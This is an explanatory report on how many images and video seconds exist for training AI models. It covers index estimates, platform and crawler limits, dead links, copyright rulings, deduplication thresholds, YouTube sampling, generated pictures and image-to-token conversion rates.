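The often-quoted figure of 136 billion images in Google's index is Broz's own estimate for 2023. He says Google has confirmed no figure since 2010, but PetaPixel's article leaves this out. His estimate implies that the index grew 22% a year from 10 billion in 2010. Between 2005 and 2010 it had grown tenfold, or 58% a year, and at that rate it would have reached about 4 trillion by 2023. The official figures are too old to show how fast it grew after 2010. Broz also writes that the index could reach 382 trillion images by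 2030, but he must mean billion, since he expects only about 30 trillion photographs to exist by then.

A stock of roughly 100 billion indexed images is plausible to within a factor of a few, although the figure for Google is a guess. Some independent evidence comes from TinEye, a search engine that finds copies of a picture. It had indexed about 79 billion images as of 2026, according to a directory of web archives by Archivarix, though TinEye itself says only that it has billions. TinEye usually leaves out pictures from Facebook, Instagram and Twitter because most social media sites forbid indexing of their users' images, so its count is closer to the size of the open web than to the number of pictures people have made public.

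### Pictures that only one company can use

Public posts on a platform may be out of reach for everyone except its owner. Meta selected the training images for DINOv3 from about 17 billion public Instagram pictures. If Broz's extrapolation for Instagram is roughly right, users share that many in about two weeks, so Meta could draw on far more. A rival would have to crawl Instagram, which prohibits crawling.

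Even a platform's owner has limited access to the images shared on it. WhatsApp carries almost half of the shared images in Broz's estimate, and it encrypts messages so that Meta cannot read them in transit. In 2025, Meta's Facebook began asking some users for permission to upload photographs from their phone's camera roll, including ones they had never posted, so that it could suggest collages and edits. Meta said it would not train AI on these pictures unless users edited them with its AI tools or shared them. Features like this can make saved pictures obtainable for a single company.

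Developers outside the companies know less and less about such collections. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that image-model developers have become cautious about disclosing their training data, which makes it hard to tell how much current models still depend on public datasets.

### Crawler restrictions

Developers without a platform of their own use crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy their contents. A site can forbid crawling in its terms of service or in a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages crawlers may not visit, but a crawler can ignore both. The site can also run software that detects and blocks automated visitors.

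The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI training data, found that 45% of the text in C4, a web text dataset, comes from sites whose terms of service restrict crawling. Full blocks in robots.txt covered only about 5% of C4's text, but more than a quarter of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) cites the 45% figure more broadly, as the share of previously accessible content in major datasets that had become restricted by early 2024, giving it as an upper limit. These studies include no comparable rate for images, and picture-heavy sites may have different restrictions from news sites.

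The cost of downloads gives sites a reason to restrict access. The same paper points out that hosts, which are often public institutions such as museums and libraries, pay for outgoing traffic. If thousands of developers each download the same collection, the host pays for thousands of downloads. The paper proposes storing the images once and distributing them from there, so that developers no longer visit the original sites.

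### Dead links

The largest public image datasets contain links to images, not the image files themselves. LAION-5B, which the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022, lists 5.86 billion image links, each with the text that accompanied the image. LAION took them from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of public web pages. Developers have to download each image from its original site.

Computing power is a minor obstacle to downloading the images. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes a tool that lets one ordinary machine fetch 100 million images in 20 hours, and ten machines fetch the whole list in a week. A bigger obstacle is that addresses stop working when sites delete pictures, move them or close down.

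*Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found that about 10% of LAION-5B's links were dead a year after the dataset's release. Some images that still download are also of no use to a developer. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes downloading images from DataComp, which is also a list of web addresses. The download had covered 372 million of its 941 million target addresses when progress was recorded. Filtering removed files that would not open and images that failed quality checks. The most common reason for rejecting a downloaded image was a shorter side under 256 pixels. A developer who accepts smaller images would keep more.

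The images lost to dead links are not a random sample, which makes the losses matter more. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) compared 1,000 images that failed to download from CommonPool, the unfiltered collection behind DataComp, with 1,000 that succeeded. On average, the failed images had been slightly larger, with more faces and higher CLIP scores. CLIP scores measure how well a picture matches its text, and DataComp's creators used them as a sign of quality. The differences were small, but they mean a list loses its better pictures slightly faster than its worse ones.

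Archives can recover few of the images whose web addresses have failed. The researchers looked up 1,000 of these addresses in the Wayback Machine, which keeps old copies of web pages, and found a record for 21.3%. Most of those records dated from before 2022.

A developer who needs a fixed number of images can simply replace dead links with other addresses from the same list. *Theia* (2026) describes how researchers did this when they rebuilt part of Incidents1M, a dataset of disaster photographs published as a list of addresses. They wanted exactly 100,000 intact images, so their program took a new address from the remaining 1.7 million whenever a download failed permanently. It also checked each file before keeping it, because some servers send an error page under an image's name. This method works only while spare addresses remain, so it cannot help a developer who wants every image on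 the list.

The image at a web address can also change after a dataset's compilers have seen it. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) warns that this allows data poisoning, in which an attacker replaces images to corrupt models trained on them.

LAION withdrew LAION-5B's entire list of links after researchers used it to find over a thousand images of child sexual abuse. In 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion image-text pairs. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), LAION worked with child-protection organizations to compare its list with over 16 million digital fingerprints of illegal pictures and their addresses, and removed 2,236 links without opening the pictures.

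### Copyright

An image that is easy to download may still be unlawful to copy, depending on the country and the purpose. Courts in Germany and England have ruled on image datasets and models, but neither country's courts have settled when images can lawfully be copied to train AI.

The German case concerns a photograph that LAION downloaded from a picture agency's website in 2021 to check whether it matched its description. The photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court rejected his claim, ruling that German law allows such copying for scientific research. The city's higher court rejected his appeal in December 2025. It also applied a second exception, open to companies, which permits automated analysis of lawfully accessible works unless the rights holder has opted out in a machine-readable form. The agency's website had forbidden automated downloads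 in ordinary English, and the court found that this did not meet the requirement in 2021. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

Both rulings are about copying pictures to build a dataset, which happens before training. If the higher court's reasoning stands, companies can lawfully collect a large part of the published pictures in Germany, and rights holders can withdraw theirs by adding a few lines of code to a website. Software has become much better at reading ordinary sentences since 2021, so a court might now accept a refusal written in plain language.

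Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in England. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom, so the court did not decide whether a developer may copy pictures for training there. In November 2025, the High Court rejected Getty's narrower argument that the finished model was itself an illegal copy, because the model does not store the pictures. The judge did find limited trademark infringement, because some early versions produced images with Getty's watermarks. She later gave Getty permission to appeal the ruling on the narrower copyright argument.

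Developers who want to avoid the question can use only pictures with a documented free license or an expired copyright. These are hard to select from a web list because the original source of a LAION image is often unknown, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*. Its alternative is CommonCatalog, a collection of photographs under Creative Commons licenses, which let others reuse a work on stated conditions. *Public Domain 12M* offers about 12 million images, roughly one for every 460 pairs in Re-LAION-5B.

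## Duplicates, video frames and AI-generated pictures

An image may add nothing to a training set if it repeats one already there. Websites repost each other's pictures, phones take bursts of almost identical photographs, and one second of a video often looks like the next. A count of usable images has to leave out these repeats, so it depends on how alike two pictures must be to count as one. AI generators can also produce any number of new pictures without adding much that a model could not learn from existing photographs.

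### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

Exact duplicates are identical files, such as a press photograph that two newspapers uploaded unchanged. Near-duplicates are altered copies of the same picture, such as smaller, cropped, mirrored or watermarked versions. Semantic duplicates are different pictures of the same thing, such as two tourists' photographs of the Eiffel Tower from the same spot.

Researchers use these words differently. In *SemDeDup*, Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) used "semantic duplicates" for altered copies and "semantically redundant" for different pictures with similar content, such as two photographs of different golden retrievers in different parks. They argued that each additional picture of this kind gives a model less new information, until the gain is close to zero.

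To find exact duplicates, a program computes a checksum for each file, a short string that is the same for identical files. *Dataset Collections* (2026), a paper on medical scans, points out that even a small change in a file's compression or descriptive data produces a completely different checksum. This method therefore misses copies of a photograph that a website has saved again at lower quality.

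A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of what a picture looks like. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) describes a common way to compute one. The program turns the picture gray, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and breaks it down into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark. It keeps the 64 coarsest patterns and writes a 1 for each one whose strength is above the median and a 0 for each one below. Two pictures count as duplicates if their 64-digit fingerprints differ in at most two places, while *Pixelis* (2026) allows eight.

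For any fingerprint, 2,081 possible fingerprints lie within two digits of it and about 5.1 billion lie within eight. If the fingerprints of unrelated pictures were spread evenly over all the possibilities, a matching limit of eight digits would give each picture in a pool of 2 billion about 0.6 accidental matches, and a limit of two would give almost none. In a pool of 10 trillion, the limit of eight would give each picture nearly 2,800. Accidental matches would be more common than this in practice because real fingerprints bunch together, since many photographs have a bright sky above dark ground. So a limit that works for one dataset could not be used to count the world's images.

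Hashes also miss many altered copies. Aubin and colleagues found that after a flip, a crop or a change of background, the hashes of two copies can differ as much as those of unrelated pictures. For these cases researchers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces to summarize a picture. They measure how alike two embeddings are by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and lower the more they diverge. *Institutional Books* (2026), which extracts illustrations from scanned books, uses hashes first because they take little compute, then embeddings to find duplicates such as the same engraving in two editions.

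The choice of network affects which pictures count as alike. SSCD, a network that several recent projects use, was trained to give altered copies of a picture nearly the same embedding. CLIP was trained to match pictures with text, so it also gives similar embeddings to different pictures of the same subject.

Comparing every image with every other becomes impractical in large datasets. For the 440 million images that Abbas and colleagues studied, it would take about 2 × 10^17 comparisons. They instead sorted the images into 50,000 clusters of similar embeddings and compared only images within the same cluster, which cut the number of comparisons by a factor of tens of thousands. This method misses duplicates that fall in different clusters.

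### Why the number of unique images depends on a threshold

Abbas and colleagues used a series of thresholds to remove duplicates from LAION-440M, a filtered part of the LAION collection. They kept one image from each group of duplicates. The next table shows how many images remained at each threshold.

| Similarity at which two images count as duplicates | Images left (millions) | Share of the original |
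|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 350 | 79.6% |
| 0.97 | 317 | 72.1% |
| 0.93 | 279 | 63.4% |
| 0.876 | 220 | 49.9% |
| 0.835 | 175 | 39.8% |
| 0.795 | 134 | 30.5% |
| 0.74 | 87 | 19.8% |

The same dataset holds 350 million unique images by one rule and 87 million by another. No threshold clearly separates copies from merely similar pictures. At the strictest thresholds, the program mostly removed copies that people could hardly tell apart. As the thresholds loosened, it removed altered versions, such as the same product shown with different margins in several online shops, and then different pictures of similar objects.

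Researchers who inspected pairs by eye also reached different conclusions about which SSCD similarities indicate near-duplicates. Aubin and colleagues concluded that pairs above 0.75 were consistently near-duplicates. Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026) also inspected pairs scored by SSCD for *GPIC*, a dataset of freely licensed pictures, and found that those above 0.90 still included distinct images with a changed pose or viewpoint. Some pairs between 0.95 and 0.9625 looked different too.

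The two teams had different pictures and different needs. Aubin and colleagues took most of their pictures from web pages, where a close match is usually an edited copy, and they had already removed the easily detected duplicates with hashes. Almost 88% of the GPIC pictures came from Flickr, whose members upload bursts of photographs. Chandrasegaran and colleagues also found freely licensed images expensive to collect, so they preferred keeping a duplicate to losing a distinct picture.

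Under their final rule, they removed the lower-resolution image from any pair with a similarity above 0.9625. They also linked all pairs above 0.90, and where the links joined five or more images, they kept only one. So a burst of five similar shots could shrink to one picture, while a burst of four with the same similarities kept all four.

If picture A resembles B and B resembles C, linking puts all three in one group, even if A and C have little in common. *VL-Dedup* (2026) cites earlier work which found that the grouping method changes the result, so two teams using the same network and threshold could still count different numbers of unique images.

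### Duplicates in real collections

The best-known measurement of duplicates comes from *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (Webster, Simon and colleagues, 2023). LAION-2B is the part of LAION-5B with English text, about 2.1 billion images. The researchers compressed each image's CLIP embedding so that one machine with 32 gigabytes of memory could search the whole collection in several days. Three versions of their method flagged 625 million, 640 million and 682 million images as duplicates, which they rounded to 700 million, or a third of the collection.

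They then checked 100,000 of the flagged images against the uncompressed embeddings and confirmed about 91%. At that rate, about 620 million of the largest count would be confirmed, or 30% of the collection. But the method also missed duplicates. When they ran a full search for 10,000 images using the uncompressed embeddings, about 9,000 came up as near-duplicates, a share so high that the threshold in that test was probably too loose. They wanted to find many duplicates quickly, not all of them, so a third is a rough figure that could be too high or too low.

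Repeats can also do harm, because a text-to-image model that has seen one picture thousands of times may reproduce it. Webster and colleagues took the captions of 100 of the most duplicated images, had Stable Diffusion make nine pictures from each, and found several exact copies. One of the copied images occurred more than 5,000 times in LAION-2B. An earlier team had needed 175 million generated pictures to find 94 copies. Some heavily repeated images were not copied, so the number of repeats is only one of the causes.

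Abbas and colleagues measured how removing duplicates affects performance by training CLIP models of one size on LAION-440M and on smaller versions of it, each for 32 passes through its dataset. Removing 37% of the images did not lower the ImageNet score. Removing half lowered it from 68.74% to 68.27%, and removing 60% lowered it to 66.90%. Removing the same number of images at random lowered the score much more. One cluster of images held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another held about 318,000 copies of an icon reading "Image not found".

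Part of the loss came from shorter training. With 32 passes over half the images, the model trained for half as many steps. When Abbas and colleagues let it train for three-quarters of the original number of steps, it reached 69.21% and beat the model trained on all the images. Results also varied widely among the 24 tests that were averaged. With 37% of the images removed, the change in score ranged from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 15.3.

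"Half of a web dataset is redundant" is therefore a fair summary for models of that size, trained on that dataset for that long. The removed images may still have contained information that a larger model, or one trained for fewer passes, could have used.

Newer projects have removed smaller shares:

| Collection | Share removed as duplicates |
|---|---|
| LAION-2B (Webster and colleagues, 2023) | About a third |
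| Video clips for *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) | About 30% |
| Training images for *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) | About 20% |
| MONET (Aubin and colleagues, 2026) | About 19% |
| GPIC (Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) | About 8% |

Aubin and colleagues report that the image pool for MONET had shrunk by 8.0% after deduplication, but they measure this from 121.1 million images, after they had already removed 19.7 million repeats within individual sources. Counting those, they removed about 26.9 million duplicates from 140.8 million images. Web addresses and hashes caught four-fifths of the duplicates, and SSCD caught the rest.

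Aubin and colleagues counted duplicates after cutting 2.8 billion web images to 91 million by dropping small and unattractive ones. Many copies of a web picture are thumbnails, which the size limit would already have removed. In GPIC, the low share reflects the source and the cautious rule. The smaller shares therefore do not mean that the web has become less repetitive.

A sample also holds a smaller share of duplicates than the collection it comes from. Suppose that every picture in a collection has exactly one copy, so that half of the images are repeats. Somebody who draws 3% of the images at random will find the twin of any given picture only 3% of the time, and the sample will look almost free of duplicates. Chandrasegaran and colleagues had to allow for this when they planned their work. They removed duplicates from six samples of between 108,000 and 3.4 million images, fitted the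 curve

D = A · N^β

where D is the number of images removed, N is the size of the sample, and A and β are constants that come from the fit, and extended it to the full 110 million. At a threshold of 0.95 it predicted 9.6 million removals. The lower thresholds would have removed too many, so they ruled them out before the expensive final run.

A dataset of a few billion web pictures probably has a smaller share of repeats than the web as a whole. Neither share is much of a guide to the trillions of photographs on phones, most of which never leave them. Photo industry forecasts count each photograph once, when it is taken, and the platform model of Villalobos and colleagues already divides by 5 to 15 shares per picture, so subtracting another third for copies would remove the same repeats twice. Both estimates still include bursts, retakes and other different pictures of the same thing, and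 nobody has measured how common those are in private collections.

### How researchers sampled YouTube

Repeats matter most in video, because Epoch AI's estimates count each second as one image. The number of seconds is based on *Dialing for Videos*, by McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023). YouTube offers no random sample of its videos, and searches and recommendations mostly lead to popular ones, so the researchers looked for videos by guessing their addresses.

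Every YouTube video has an 11-character code in its web address. The first ten characters can each take 64 values and the last can take 16, so there are 2^64 possible codes, or about 18.4 quintillion. If one in every 1.4 billion randomly chosen codes leads to a video, there must be about 13 billion videos. Zuckerman (2023), one of the researchers who used this method, compares it in *How big is YouTube?* to dialing random telephone numbers in one area code to learn how many are in use.

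Testing codes one at a time would have taken too long. YouTube's search ignores capitalization, and the team used this and other shortcuts to test about 32,000 codes with each query. About one query in 50,000 found a video. Those rounded figures give 2^64 ÷ (32,000 × 50,000), or 11.5 billion videos. Zuckerman's more exact estimate was 13.3 billion.

The first dataset held 10,016 videos. According to TechSpot, the team tried more than 18 trillion codes to find them, with about 1.87 billion failures for each success. From that rate, the team first estimated that YouTube had just under 10 billion videos, using data collected in 2022. *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023), a summary by the team's home institution, the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, now gives 14 billion. Much of the difference is growth, since the team estimated that people uploaded over 4 billion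 videos in 2023. With about 10,000 videos found, random error should be only about 1%, so the method is far more precise than any available for still images.

The team now uses a faster method. The search engine also finds a video by the part of its code before a hyphen, so a program can try short beginnings instead of whole codes. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) reported in *TubeStats and TokStats* that this takes a few hours and that the results were close enough to those of the slower method. But sampling has become harder to sustain because YouTube blocks automated queries more often and has changed how it delivers video, which breaks researchers' tools. Zheng and colleagues partly attribute this to companies that copy videos to train AI.

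### Whether a second of video is one image

Epoch AI's total of 8.6 trillion seconds comes from 14 billion videos averaging 615 seconds each. RedShark News' *YouTube statistics highlight one of the problems with the creator economy* gives the median length as 64 seconds, so the shorter half of the videos can hold at most 0.45 trillion seconds, or 5% of the total. The other 95% is in the longer half, where a small number of very long videos has a large influence. One ten-hour recording in a sample of 10,000 raises the average by 3.6 seconds, so a hundred of them would account for more than half of the 615.

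A newer estimate gives a similar total length. Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia estimated there were 29 billion videos at the end of 2025, with a combined length of 280,000 years. That is 8.8 trillion seconds, or about 305 seconds per video. The number of videos had doubled in two years, but their total length had hardly changed. This is possible if nearly all the new videos are short, and Omdia says that Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos, make up over 90% of new uploads. Fifteen billion 30-second videos would add less than half a trillion seconds. The small change in total length fits less well with the upload rate of 500 hours a minute, which would have added almost two trillion seconds. The article does not explain Omdia's method.

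The more serious doubt is whether each second of video should count as a separate image. At one image a second, a one-hour lecture with 40 slides, recorded by a fixed camera, counts as 3,600 images. Ignoring the lecturer's gestures, it contains about 40 different pictures, one for each slide. Counting every clearly different pose might raise that to a few hundred. For this lecture, the rule overstates the number of different pictures by a factor of between ten and 90.

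Video of a street from a moving car has more variety. At 50 kilometers an hour, the car covers about 14 meters a second, so frames one second apart show mostly the same buildings from slightly different positions, while frames ten seconds apart show different ones. The rule counts ten minutes of driving as 600 images, but they contain about 60 separate views, plus some more for the people and cars that pass in between. If the camera is on a lamppost instead, the background stays the same and only the passers-by are new.

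A few kinds of video come close to the rule, such as film trailers, which may cut to a new shot every second or two. But lectures, recorded meetings and long game sessions are common on YouTube, and long recordings make up most of the total running time. When the team watched part of its sample, nearly 30% of the videos were about video games, a category in which thousands of hours of footage show the same few scenes.

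If only one second of video in ten gives a separate image, YouTube holds 0.86 trillion images instead of 8.6 trillion, and its share of a combined stock that includes 10 trillion photographs falls from 46% to 8%. If one second in 60 does, its share is about 1%. These ratios are illustrations, because none of the studies here measured the number of distinct frames in a random sample of videos. The closest measurements are of repeats between clips, such as the 30% that the Cosmos project removed, and these are in addition to the repeats within each clip.

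Researchers also disagree on how to treat frames that are similar but not identical. Abbas and colleagues give a view of the same scene from a slightly different position as an example of a semantic duplicate, and neighboring video frames usually fit that description. Aubin and colleagues kept different frames from the same series as long as their similarity was below 0.75, because they thought the variety was useful. A model may learn something from frames of a bicycle turning a corner that it would not learn from one photograph of the bicycle. But a forecast that gives each extra frame the same weight as a new photograph will put the date when images run out too late.

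### Counting AI-generated pictures

The photo-industry forecasts leave out AI-generated pictures. The number of these pictures is hard to establish because people make them with many companies' products and on their own computers, where nobody keeps a count. People would have to generate about 5.5 billion a day to match the roughly 2 trillion photographs they take each year. Even a far smaller number could make up a noticeable share of the images on the open web, since only a small fraction of photographs reaches it.

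Measuring the share of new web images that are AI-generated requires a way to recognize them. Some generators attach a record of origin to the file or hide a mark in the pixels, but many do neither, and the record is lost when a website strips the file's metadata. For images without a record or mark, researchers need a detector, a model that learns to tell generated pictures from photographs, and even a small error rate can make a survey's results unreliable.

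Suppose that 3% of the pictures on a set of websites are generated, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the photographs. It will correctly flag 2.7% of all the pictures and wrongly flag 4.85%. A researcher who reports the total would put the generated share at 7.6%, more than twice the true figure, and about two-thirds of the flagged pictures would be real. The researcher can correct the total if the two error rates are known, but those rates change whenever a new generator comes out or a website compresses its pictures more heavily. Readers therefore need the detector's error rate on ordinary photographs to interpret an estimate of the generated share of the web.

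The date of a collection is a more dependable guide to how many of its pictures are AI-generated. LAION released LAION-5B in March 2022, before text-to-image programs became widely popular, so very few of its pictures can be AI-generated. Developers who collect pictures from the web today can't assume the same.

Deduplication leaves most AI-generated pictures in place. Aubin and colleagues added 14.3 million of them to MONET, from three generators, and 13.8 million remained after all the filtering and duplicate checks, making up 13% of the finished dataset. Copy detection finds pictures that resemble others in the pool, and a generator can make endless pictures that do not. If generated pictures counted toward the stock, the stock would have no upper limit and would never run out.

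### Training on generated pictures

Whether AI-generated pictures should count depends on what a model learns from them. Aubin and colleagues tested this by training six text-to-image models on different proportions of ImageNet photographs and pictures from a generator called FLUX.2-klein-4B. Each model trained for 400,000 steps, and only the proportions changed. The table shows two measures. FID compares a large set of the model's pictures with real photographs, and lower is better. The diversity score measures how much ten pictures made from the same request differ from one another, and higher is better.

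| Generated share of the training pictures | FID | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 8.3 | 0.59 |
| 25% | 8.0 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 7.6 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 7.2 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 15.0 | 0.47 |

Generated pictures did not hurt results when they made up as much as 75% of the training set, and may have helped slightly. The models also followed written requests more closely. When no real photographs remained, FID more than doubled and the pictures made for a given request became much more alike. Chance may explain some of the small differences among the first five rows, but the jump in the last row is too large for that.

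Experiments that replace all the real images and experiments that add generated ones to them can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same pictures. A simplified case shows why. Suppose that a generator learns only one thing, the average brightness of photographs, and learns it from n real ones. Its estimate will be off by some amount because n is limited. Call the expected squared error v. Now let it make n pictures and train a second generator on those alone. The second one starts from the first one's mistake and adds a new one of the same size, so its error is 2v. After k rounds the error is

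E = k · v

If each new generator trains on the real photographs together with everything generated so far, the new pictures are only one part in k of the pile in round k. Their error counts for 1/k, and its square for 1/k², so that

E = v · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

This sum never goes above about 1.65. After ten rounds, replacing gives an error of 10v and adding gives about 1.55v. Adding gives a smaller error because the real photographs stay in the pile and keep the average from drifting, whereas replacing removes them.

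Even in the second case, though, the error never falls below v. The generated pictures make the pile ten times larger without teaching the model anything more about brightness, while ten times as many real photographs would have cut the error to a tenth. This result matters more for a forecast of the image supply, because it shows that generated pictures can be harmless in training and still not replace new photographs.

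The gain in Aubin and colleagues' experiment does not contradict this, because their generator, another company's FLUX.2-klein-4B, had almost certainly learned from far more than ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. Its pictures could pass on some of what it had learned from the additional data, such as how a written request relates to a scene. A developer who has already used most of the world's good images has no larger collection to draw on, and could expect a smaller gain. Aubin and colleagues left open how generated pictures affect training at large scale.

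A generator can still fill gaps in that situation by making pictures of combinations that photographers seldom record. Each picture comes with the text that produced it, so it needs no separate caption. Aubin and colleagues used 2% to 3% of their processor time for generation, or roughly one second per picture, compared with about six seconds of total processing for each image in the finished dataset. At that speed, generating 10 billion pictures, the number used to train SigLIP 2, would take nearly 3 million processor-hours, and 10 trillion would take nearly 3 billion.

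Epoch AI left generated data out of its 2024 projections. Its researchers warned of model collapse, in which models get worse when they rely too heavily on other models' output. They also thought generated data would probably help with shortages, especially in fields like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. No comparable check exists for pictures. A program can test whether a generated image matches its request or looks sharp, but it cannot look up whether the species of bird shown really has feathers of that color.

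## Counting images or counting tokens

A count of images gives a thumbnail the same weight as a museum's high-resolution scan. That is good enough for comparing image collections, but forecasters who want to know whether images could make up for a shortage of text need a common unit for both. They usually convert images into tokens, the units that a language model takes as input. A token of English text is about 0.8 words. Published conversion rates range from 2 to 1,024 tokens per image, so 10 trillion images could equal anywhere from 4% of the text on the indexed web to 20 times all of it.

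### Why an image has no natural size

According to Our World in Data's notes on training data (2026), no unit fits every field, and the data might be counted in tokens for text models, pictures for image models and clips for video models. Tokens suit text because different programs that split text into tokens give nearly the same count. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues ran three such programs on 1,000 web pages and got averages of 621, 645 and 653 tokens a page.

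File size doesn't work as a common unit for images and text. A high-resolution photograph takes up about 2 megabytes and a token of text about 4 bytes, so one photograph of a parking lot would count as 500,000 tokens, or about four 100,000-word novels.

Counting tokens has a different problem. Many image networks cut a picture into small squares and treat each as a token. With squares 14 pixels wide, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels makes 256 tokens, a 32-pixel thumbnail about 5, and a 12-megapixel phone photograph about 61,000. Developers normally shrink large pictures first, so the number of tokens depends on how much computing they want to use as well as on what the picture shows.

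### What a picture reveals about its caption

The lowest rate comes from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which tested how much easier a caption is to predict when the model can see the picture. Seeing a picture of 32 by 32 pixels reduced the loss on its caption by about 8 nats. The best models had a loss of about 2.6 nats per token of text, so the picture provided about as much information as three tokens (8 ÷ 2.6).

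This number leaves out everything in a picture that the caption does not mention. If the caption is "my dog", the color of the sofa is not counted. Henighan and colleagues also noted that much of the text in their data had little to do with the picture beside it.

Based on the trend in its results, the same paper estimates that even a perfect model would need 6,806 nats to specify every pixel of an average 32-pixel picture. At 2.6 nats per token, that is about 2,600 tokens. One thumbnail is therefore equivalent to 3 tokens if we measure what it reveals about its caption, or 2,600 if we measure all of its pixels, though much of the pixel information describes slight variations in color that teach a model little.

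The lower number also depends on the size of the model. Henighan and colleagues found that the information shared between picture and caption grew with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and their estimate comes from models with about a billion parameters. A larger model would get somewhat more than three tokens' worth of information from the same thumbnail.

### Redrawing a picture from a few tokens

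In August 2024, Epoch AI based its central rate of 22 tokens per image on a program that compresses pictures. The program encodes a picture of 256 by 256 pixels as 32 tokens, and a second network redraws the picture from them. Each token is one of 2,048 possible entries, so it takes 11 bits, while a token from a typical text vocabulary of 65,536 entries takes 16. Epoch AI therefore scaled the 32 tokens down to 32 × 11/16 = 22. The top of its range, 290, comes from a similar program that uses 256 tokens of 18 bits each.

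The scaling assumes that a text token carries its full 16 bits. But text is fairly predictable, and OpenAI's models needed only 2.6 nats, or 3.75 bits, per token. At that rate, the 352 bits in the 32 image tokens would equal 94 text tokens instead of 22. The true figure would be lower than 94, because image tokens are partly predictable too.

With 352 bits, or 44 bytes, a network that has learned what dogs and sofas look like may be able to redraw a convincing dog on a sofa. But 44 bytes cannot hold a scanned page of 400 words, whose text alone is about 500 tokens. Counting each image as 22 tokens would value a photograph of that page at less than 5% of its text.

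### What models take in

The highest rate in the August report is for Chameleon, a Meta model that handles both pictures and text and turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens. OpenAI charged for 255 tokens when a customer sent GPT-4o a picture of that size. These numbers measure how much processing a picture takes. Epoch AI called Chameleon the most straightforward comparison but left it outside the range of 2 to 290 because the other evidence suggested lower rates. It described the whole range as an extremely rough guess.

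The researchers also expected tokens per image to fall as the technology improved. A more recent model from Meta and New York University does not fit that expectation. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, shrank every picture and video frame to 224 by 224 pixels and divided it into 14-pixel squares, which makes 256 tokens, or one for every 196 pixels. Chameleon used one for every 256 pixels. The newer model is a research model, and commercial developers may have chosen differently.

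Villalobos and colleagues used 30 tokens per image in their June 2024 paper. This is the geometric mean of 3, the figure from OpenAI's caption experiment, and 300, which stands for the hundreds of tokens that image networks use (√(3 × 300) = 30). No experiment produced the number 30. The two figures measure different things, so a forecaster who considers only one of them relevant has no reason to use their mean.

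The next table applies the rates to 10 trillion images, Epoch AI's round figure for the stock, and compares the results with the 510 trillion tokens of text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for the indexed web.

| Tokens per image | Basis of the rate | Total (trillions of tokens) | Compared with web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lowest reading of the caption experiment | 20 | 4% |
| 22 | Redrawing from 32 tokens, scaled for vocabulary | 220 | 43% |
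| 30 | Geometric mean of 3 and several hundred | 300 | 59% |
| 290 | Redrawing from 256 tokens, scaled for vocabulary | 2,900 | 5.7 times |
| 1,024 | Input to Chameleon | 10,240 | 20 times |

At 2 tokens each, all the world's images would add only slightly more tokens than one large text dataset from 2024, which held about 15 trillion. The rates of tokens per image differ by a factor of 512, far more than the estimates of how many images exist.

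### Seconds of video

Both 2024 analyses counted a second of video as equal to an image, but Epoch AI also gave two reasons to think it is worth less. It estimated that people speak 2 to 10 words a second, which is 2 to 13 tokens if the useful part of a video is the speech. A second of video also takes up only about 0.2 megabytes, a tenth of the size of a high-resolution photograph. If a second of video were worth a tenth of an image, 10 trillion seconds would add 22 trillion tokens instead of 220 trillion.

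The June paper's token count for YouTube is only about a third of what its stated rate of 30 tokens a second implies, and the error carries over to its total for video. At 30 tokens a second, the YouTube count should be about 284 trillion. Dividing that by YouTube's 7% share of traffic gives about 4,050 trillion tokens for all online video, but the paper's table has 1,350 trillion. A rate of 10 tokens a second reproduces both of the paper's numbers, so Villalobos and colleagues probably calculated with 10 and described the rate as 30, perhaps after changing one and not the other. Their short version on Epoch AI's website also gives the rate as 30.

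The lower rate may be better. Villalobos and colleagues wrote in a footnote that the useful information in videos might be overwhelmingly in the spoken words, which they put at no more than 4 or 5 tokens a second. That would make 30 an upper bound. But the table's number is then an estimate at 10 tokens a second, so readers who convert it back into hours of video at 30 will get a third of the assumed length.

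### How Epoch AI's conclusion changed

Epoch AI has published three assessments of how much visual data could add to text, each more optimistic than the last, but the calculations behind them did not follow the same trend.

| | June 2024 | August 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per image | 30 | 22 | Not stated |
| Tokens per second of video | 30 in the text, 10 in effect | 22 | Not stated |
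| Seconds of video (trillions) | About 135 | About 10 | Not stated |
| Images and video (trillions of tokens) | 1,650 | 440 | Not stated |
| Web text (trillions of tokens) | 510 | 500 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Text and visual data together, as a multiple of text | 4.2 | 1.9 | Not calculated |
| Published conclusion | No large change | Plausibly triple | Might be 10 times or more |

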